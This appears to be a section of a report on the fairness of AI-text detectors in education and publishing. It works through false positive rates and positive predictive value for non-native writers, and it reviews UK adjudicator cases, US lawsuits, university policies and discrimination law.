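The web study shows how uneven this cleaning could be on a large scale. In its first set of pages, from 2019, bilingual pages made up 38% of those containing English. Removing every page flagged by the open Pangram model would have reduced that share to about 31%, although almost none of the pages contained AI text. The writers' English may have little to do with this, since the errors clustered on particular websites and the team suspects that page templates triggered them. The choice of detector also matters a great deal. In a sample of 20,100 of these older pages, the open model flagged 1,593 and Pangram 4 flagged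 two.

Researchers can avoid most of this harm by keeping the flagged material, marking it, and reporting their results with and without it. In surveys, they can also compare the share flagged in each language group before deciding whether to exclude any answers.

Cleaning a dataset with a detector causes a particular problem for research on detectors. Suppose a team collects new essays by English learners and removes those that a detector flags, to keep only human writing. The detector's false positive rate on the remaining essays is then zero, even if it wrongly flagged many of the essays that were removed. If a company trained its next detector on the remaining essays, the training data would include none of the human prose that the old detector misjudged, and the new one could learn to make the same mistakes.

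## Using detectors to enforce rules on AI use

Researchers can correct an estimate for a detector's average errors, but a university misconduct panel has to decide whether one student broke a rule. The panel needs to know what share of flagged texts by writers like that student are AI-generated (the positive predictive value).

In the invented example, a tenth of texts are AI-generated. For every 1,000 texts in each group, the detector correctly flags 90, but it wrongly flags 9 by native writers and 54 by non-native writers. So 91% of its flags are right for native writers, but only 62.5% are right for non-native writers. A panel that treated every flag as proof would be wrong about more than a third of the non-native writers it punished.

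The positive predictive value (PPV) also depends on how many people use AI. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that are AI-generated and $D$ is the detection rate, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

| Share of texts that are AI-generated | PPV, native writers | PPV, non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 23% |
| 10% | 91% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 97% | 87% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% |

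In a class where hardly anyone uses AI, most flags on non-native writers' work would be wrong. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by the British think tank HEPI, 12% of UK undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide to which row of the table applies, because they count students rather than essays and some students won't have admitted it.

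Now suppose that non-native writers use AI for 40% of their texts and native writers for 10%. A flag is then right 91% of the time in both groups, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that its flags are equally reliable for both. But a non-native student who didn't use AI would still be six times as likely to be flagged as a native student who didn't. When two groups use AI at different rates, no detector that produces false positives can have the same false positive rate, detection rate and positive predictive value in both.

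### From a flag to a finding

Odds make it easier to combine a flag with other evidence. In the original example, the odds that a text is AI-generated are 1 to 9 before checking. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. This ratio is 90 for native writers and 15 for non-native writers, so the odds become 10 to 1 for a native writer and 5 to 3 for a non-native one.

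Universities often decide these cases on the balance of probability, which means a panel only has to find misconduct more likely than not. The *Casework note* on AI and misconduct from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, mentions this standard. Odds of 5 to 3 meet it, so a panel that relied on the flag alone could apply the standard correctly and still be wrong about three in every eight non-native writers it punished.

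A panel might reasonably want more certainty than that. Kirichenko argues that a missed AI text does little harm, while a false accusation does the writer a lot of harm and is hard to rebut. If a university thinks one wrongful punishment is as bad as ten missed cases, it should require odds of at least 10 to 1 that AI wrote the text. A flag on a native writer's text just reaches those odds. To reach them, a flag on a non-native writer's text needs other evidence that is six times as likely to appear if AI wrote the text as if the student did. Invented references might qualify, but a teacher's feeling that the prose sounds like a chatbot probably wouldn't, because the detector may have responded to the same features of the prose.

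### Repeated checks on the same student

A student might hand in twenty essays during a degree. If a detector's errors were independent, an honest native writer would have an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, and an honest non-native writer would have a 71% chance.

If a detector wrongly flags one of a student's essays because of its style, it is more likely to wrongly flag the next one, because people keep many of their writing habits from one essay to the next. Forensic linguists use these habits to identify authors, as Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*.

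If a tenth of non-native writers have a style that gets 42% of their honest essays flagged, and the rest have 2% flagged, the group's average is still 6%, but most of the false flags fall on that tenth.

| Over 20 honest essays by a non-native writer | Everyone has a 6% risk | A tenth have a 42% risk, the rest 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false flags | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one | 71% | 40% |
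| Chance of five or more | 0.6% | 10% |

Fewer students get a false flag in the second case, but some get one repeatedly. A panel could easily mistake repeated flags for proof of AI use. If errors were independent, the detector would wrongly flag both of two honest essays only 0.36% of the time, so a second flag would look like strong confirmation. But with the uneven risks in the table, an honest student who has had one false flag has a 30% chance of another on the next essay.

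The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* summarises a complaint from an autistic student whose university had accepted that detection software wrongly flagged an earlier essay. When the software flagged another essay, the student pointed to the earlier error and supplied planning notes, but a panel found misconduct and gave a mark of zero. The OIA upheld the complaint because the panel hadn't properly considered the student's evidence and had relied on material it never shared with the student. The university then reconsidered and found no misconduct. The OIA did not decide whether the software was biased against this student's style, but a university that has cleared a student once should give a second flag less weight than the first.

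### Surveys of students and teachers

Surveys can show how often students report false accusations, but not how many accusations are false. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI on their assignments. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The paper also cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers reported using detectors regularly. It gives no sample sizes, exact questions, or separate figure for non-native writers.

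Survey answers can't show whether these accusations were correct. Some of the teenagers may have used AI and denied it, while others may have lost marks over a false flag that their teacher never mentioned. The 10% is also a share of students, each of whom hands in many assignments, so it is not a false positive rate. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 18% of honest students at least once in twenty essays, if its errors were independent.

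The racial gap may come more from teachers than from detectors. When Stowe and colleagues tested detectors on American school essays, most of the detectors flagged Black pupils' essays less often than average. The study didn't cover commercial detectors, which schools mostly use, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But if commercial detectors behave similarly, teachers must be suspecting Black pupils more often for reasons other than detector results, or acting on a larger share of the flags against them.

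International students make up 24% of UK higher education students and 51% of postgraduates, according to *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026). In a comment on that article, Isabelle Bambury of Studiosity, a company that sells study support, cites a 2026 survey that Studiosity ran with YouGov. Among students who use AI, 75% were stressed about false accusations from detectors, compared with 81% of international students. The survey measured worry, which can come from news stories as well as real accusations, and the difference between the groups is fairly small.

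### Complaints to the UK adjudicator

The OIA published six case summaries about AI in July 2025. Five concern students whose universities suspected them of using it. Aformeziem writes that three of the cases involved international or second-language students, but the summaries identify only two.

In one of those two, Turnitin had flagged a high percentage of an international student's assignment as AI-generated. The university held a viva (an oral examination on the work) and then a misconduct panel. According to the university, the student admitted in the viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms, because English was not their first language. The university also had not asked for notes or drafts, although its procedures required this, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be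 less reliable for non-native speakers.

The OIA partly upheld that complaint and recommended a fresh decision on the misconduct allegations. It did not find that the student was innocent or that Turnitin is less reliable for non-native speakers. It accepted the university's separate finding of collusion, because someone else had given the student more help than the proofreading policy allowed.

The other international student also had to attend a viva after Turnitin flagged their work. The examiners decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough to have written it. The student replied that a long time had passed since they submitted it, and that they had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, believing the university allowed it for people whose first language isn't English. The OIA upheld this complaint in full. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva,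 had relied on the viva alone, and had not explained why it dismissed the point about Grammarly.

Aformeziem claims that UK universities frequently treat detection scores as the sole basis for misconduct proceedings. In each case in the OIA summaries that began with a flag, however, the university went on to gather or consider other evidence but handled it badly. A rule that a score may only start an inquiry would not have helped these students much, because their universities did not rely on the score alone.

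In a third case, Turnitin flagged a postgraduate's essay that also cited sources that didn't exist. The student blamed mistakes in handling a large number of sources, and supplied the correct references along with earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university hadn't explained why it rejected this account, and the university agreed to decide the case again. Invented references are much better evidence of AI use than a detector score, but a panel still has to consider whether the student could have made the errors without AI, and give reasons for its decision.

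The OIA did not uphold a complaint from a student who told examiners about using AI for a dissertation but had not declared it. It also rejected a complaint from an MBA student who ran staff feedback through a detector and concluded that AI had written part of it. The university replied that its markers used a set template. A detector could plausibly mistake writing based on a template for AI text.

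The OIA's guidance does not ban detectors, but it puts the burden of proof on the university. It tells decision-makers to understand the limits of detection software, weigh its output against other evidence, and consider whether their assumptions are biased against a student whose first language isn't English. The OIA receives few complaints about AI and suggests that students may be less likely to complain about light penalties, so its cases can't show how often universities get these decisions wrong.

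### Court cases in the United States

Students accused of using AI have had mixed results in American courts, where judges have mostly ruled on how universities reached their decisions. The clearest win for a student is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), decided by the Supreme Court, Nassau County, a New York trial court. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student, had written a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both rated it human-written. The university found a violation and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

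The judge annulled that finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason". The professor who reported Newby later wrote to him that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and the judge thought this undermined the original accusation. The university also did not let Newby bring an adviser of his choice, ignored the other detectors' results, and put the official who issued the finding in charge of the appeal. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate.

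The other detectors' results deserved consideration but were not strong evidence. If a detector labels 20% of AI texts and 99% of human texts as human-written, that label cuts the odds of AI use to about a fifth of what they were. Families can also try several detectors and submit only the favourable results, and a suspicious teacher can keep trying detectors until one flags the essay.

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, an international doctoral student, for allegedly using AI on an exam in August 2024. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) describes the exam as eight hours long, with an explicit ban on AI tools. Yang objected, among other things, to the university admitting an AI-probability score as evidence. The state Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged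 AI cheating upheld on appeal*).

But the hearing panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, not on detectors. It also cited irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. The court held that this was substantial evidence. A federal court had already dismissed a separate suit in October 2025, finding no violation of Yang's due process rights. Yang also filed a complaint of national-origin discrimination with the state's human rights department, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*.

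Yang's case shows that removing detector evidence doesn't remove the risk of error for non-native writers. Graders also mistake some human writing for AI text, and a panel that trusts them without knowing how often they do so has the same problem as one that trusts a score from an untested detector.

A third case, against Yale, is the most relevant to non-native writers, but no court has decided its main claims. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a teaching assistant picked out one of 72 final exams, partly because it was unusually long. It belonged to Thierry Rignol, a French student on an executive MBA programme. A professor then ran the text through GPTZero, which rated several answers as likely AI-written. The professor also found that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's, and that Rignol had done relatively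 badly on the question where AI was least useful.

Yale repeatedly asked for the Word file behind the PDF that Rignol had submitted. He explained only at the hearing, months after the first request, that he had written the exam in Apple Pages. Yale suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming" during the investigation, which was a separate offence from breaking the exam rules. It later decided that he had broken those rules too, and GPTZero's result was one of several grounds for that finding.

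Rignol says that GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers. His suit alleges discrimination based on his national origin and his status as a non-native writer, according to the Yale Daily News. In May 2025 a judge refused to lift his suspension while the case continued, because he had not shown an injury that would justify lifting it, according to Law360's *Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether GPTZero is biased. In August 2026 the case still seemed far from trial.

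The *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that sells essay help, lists six American lawsuits and reports no ruling that detectors are themselves unlawful. Federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to hear, and Mikros lists a technique's known or potential error rate among the factors they consider. This test could eventually matter for detectors, because a vendor that couldn't give a false positive rate for non-native writers would be in a weak position, though university panels don't have to apply it.

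### Six thousand cases at one Australian university

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). The university used Turnitin's detector, although Turnitin warns customers not to use it as the sole basis for action against a student. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

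The dismissal rate is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy. Staff may have referred some students for reasons other than a detector flag. A panel can also dismiss a correct flag for lack of evidence, or uphold a false one because an honest student kept no drafts. Nobody published the figures separately for non-native writers.

Investigations can harm students even when the case is dismissed. Some students waited six months with transcripts marked "results withheld", which could have kept them from getting graduate jobs. Much of the harm from a false flag therefore comes before any panel has weighed the evidence, so a ban on misconduct findings based only on a detector does not prevent it.

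### University rules

Some universities keep their detectors but forbid staff to rely on the score alone. The University of Adelaide's *Beyond the gut feeling* (2025) states that neither a Turnitin score nor a "feeling" about the style or grammar is sufficient evidence of misconduct. Covering both is sensible because plain or formulaic English can trigger either one. According to GradPilot, Michigan State treats detector results as potential indicators that should never be the only basis for a finding.

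Other universities have switched off AI detection, including Vanderbilt in 2023. Aformeziem lists UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026, and argues that British universities should do the same.

Do describes how Vanderbilt, which had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, calculated that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 750 wrongly flagged papers. This slightly overstates the number, because it treats every paper as human-written. If a tenth were AI-generated and the detector caught 90% of them, there would be 675 false flags and 6,750 correct ones. More than nine in ten flags would be right (the positive predictive value), but a university that acted on all of them would make hundreds of false accusations a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the accused students, which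 the positive predictive value doesn't measure.

According to the University of Melbourne's guidance page *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, Turnitin deliberately included writing by second-language learners and English users from non-English-speaking countries in its training data. This should help, but it doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Do recommends that universities publish the false positive rate they assume and compare it with their number of submissions and share of international students. A single overall rate would still hide a gap between groups, so universities should publish a rate for each group with enough essays.

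### Journals and publishers

The detector flagged very few abstracts from before ChatGPT at the cancer journals that Evanko and Di Natale studied. So if its false positive rate hadn't changed, no more than about 1% of the 2024 flags were false. An editor who saw a flagged abstract could reasonably ask its authors whether they had forgotten to disclose AI use.

An editor cannot infer much from a flag, because a non-native author might only have used a chatbot for translation or editing. Conferences face the same difficulty when they let reviewers polish their English with a chatbot but forbid them to have it write the review. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that such rules cannot currently be enforced. A ban on all AI use would be easier to enforce, but it would take away the help that non-native reviewers value most.

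Magazines and publishers can reject a text without giving a reason. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that some editors use detectors to sort a growing number of submissions. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and roughly twice as many by February 2023, when it had to close submissions temporarily. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that editors should reject submissions they suspect are AI-written without accusing the writer.

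A quiet rejection protects an honest writer's reputation, but it also hides the detector's mistakes. With the invented false positive rates, a magazine that rejected every flagged story would turn away 6% of honest stories by non-native writers and 1% of honest stories by native writers. Those writers would probably assume that the editor hadn't liked the story. Nobody would complain, so the magazine would have no reason to look for a difference between the two groups.

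Writers who learn that a detector flagged their work may change how they write. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she wrote herself. The client said the flag hadn't decided who got the job. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping her writing will look more human. Deliberate mistakes are riskier for language learners, because readers who might see them as a quirk in McGraw's writing may take them as a sign of poor English in a learner's.

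In May 2026, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared the atmosphere that detectors create to witch hunts. It also acknowledged the opposite risk, that readers will lose trust in authors and publishers if AI-generated books pass as human work.

### Discrimination law

Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In the excerpt published by Mealey's, the Yale complaint makes Title VI claims for discrimination and for retaliation after Rignol complained of discrimination.

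In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, not over a neutral policy with unequal effects. A student suing over a detector would therefore have to show that the university meant to treat people differently because of their national origin. A higher false positive rate for non-native writers can support that argument but is not enough to win the case, because it mainly shows an unequal effect. First language is also only a proxy for national origin.

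Federal agencies have had more freedom to act on unequal effects. In November 2024 the Education Department's civil rights office issued guidance on discriminatory uses of AI, and one of its examples was a detector with a higher error rate for non-native English speakers. The guidance did not create new law. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects, so a federal investigation based only on error rates is unlikely.

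GradPilot reports that a father sued the school district in Palo Alto, California, in May 2026 after Turnitin gave his son's essay on *The Crucible* an AI score of 76%. The complaint alleges that the detector flagged boys in the class far more often than girls, and that this was sex discrimination. It also includes a claim under Title VI. The case may test how well such statistics can support a discrimination claim, though a single class is a very small sample for this comparison.

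The European Union's AI Act does not mention essay detectors by name, but its list of high-risk uses in education includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes and systems intended to detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. A detector that checks exam answers could well fall into the second category. Coursework detectors may fall outside both, because a take-home essay is less clearly a "test" and estimating who wrote it does not obviously evaluate what the student has learned.

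Suppliers of high-risk systems must tell users how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for the specific groups of people it will be used on. For a detector, that could mean publishing a false positive rate for non-native writers. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

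### Human judgement and the case for detectors

If schools stop using detectors, teachers will still suspect some essays of being machine-written, and some of those teachers will be wrong. People who want schools to stop using detectors sometimes overlook this. The human annotators in Stowe and colleagues' test did only about as well as guessing. In a University of Michigan case listed by GradPilot, a student with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder says that an instructor mistook her formal style for AI. According to the complaint, which names no detector, the instructor gave the student's own outline to a chatbot and treated the similarity of the result as proof.

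Some people are much better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer reported in 2025 that five people who often used chatbots for writing, deciding by majority vote, misclassified only one of 300 articles. But few schools could have five such readers check every essay, and the study used nonfiction articles, not learners' coursework. High overall accuracy also doesn't show whether skilled readers are more likely to suspect non-native writers. Researchers could test this by giving the same readers essays on one topic, written without AI by native and non-native writers, and comparing the false positive rates, as they would with software.

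Kirichenko's point that a missed AI text does little harm is true of one essay but less true of a whole course. Students who write their own work compete for grades and scholarships with classmates who don't. Honest non-native writers may lose the most, since a chatbot can give their classmates fluent English that takes years to learn. A university that ignores AI use to protect these writers from false flags may harm them in another way.

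A detector can also help a student. Suppose a teacher thinks it equally likely that a non-native student wrote an essay or had AI write it. If the detector flags 90% of AI texts and 6% of non-native writers' own texts, and it doesn't flag this essay, the probability of AI use falls from 50% to about 10%. That could prevent an accusation based only on unusually good English. The protection is weaker with a new AI model. If the detector flags only a third of that model's texts, the probability falls only to about 41%.

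The case for detectors is strongest when the false positive rate is very low for the writers concerned. If the rate for non-native writers were 0.1% and the other invented figures stayed the same, 99% of flags would be right, and an honest student would have a 2% chance of a false flag over twenty independent essays. Some vendors report rates that low or lower, though mostly on public essay collections. If a university confirmed such a rate on its own students' work, a flag would be a better reason to ask questions than most teachers' intuition.

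A marker who sees "98% AI" before reading an essay may notice stiff phrasing and generic examples that would otherwise have seemed ordinary. The panel would then count the marker's opinion as separate evidence, even though it largely repeated the score. The university could avoid this by asking someone who hasn't seen the score to read the essay, preferably mixed in with several others from the same class, and write down any concerns about the sources, argument or facts.
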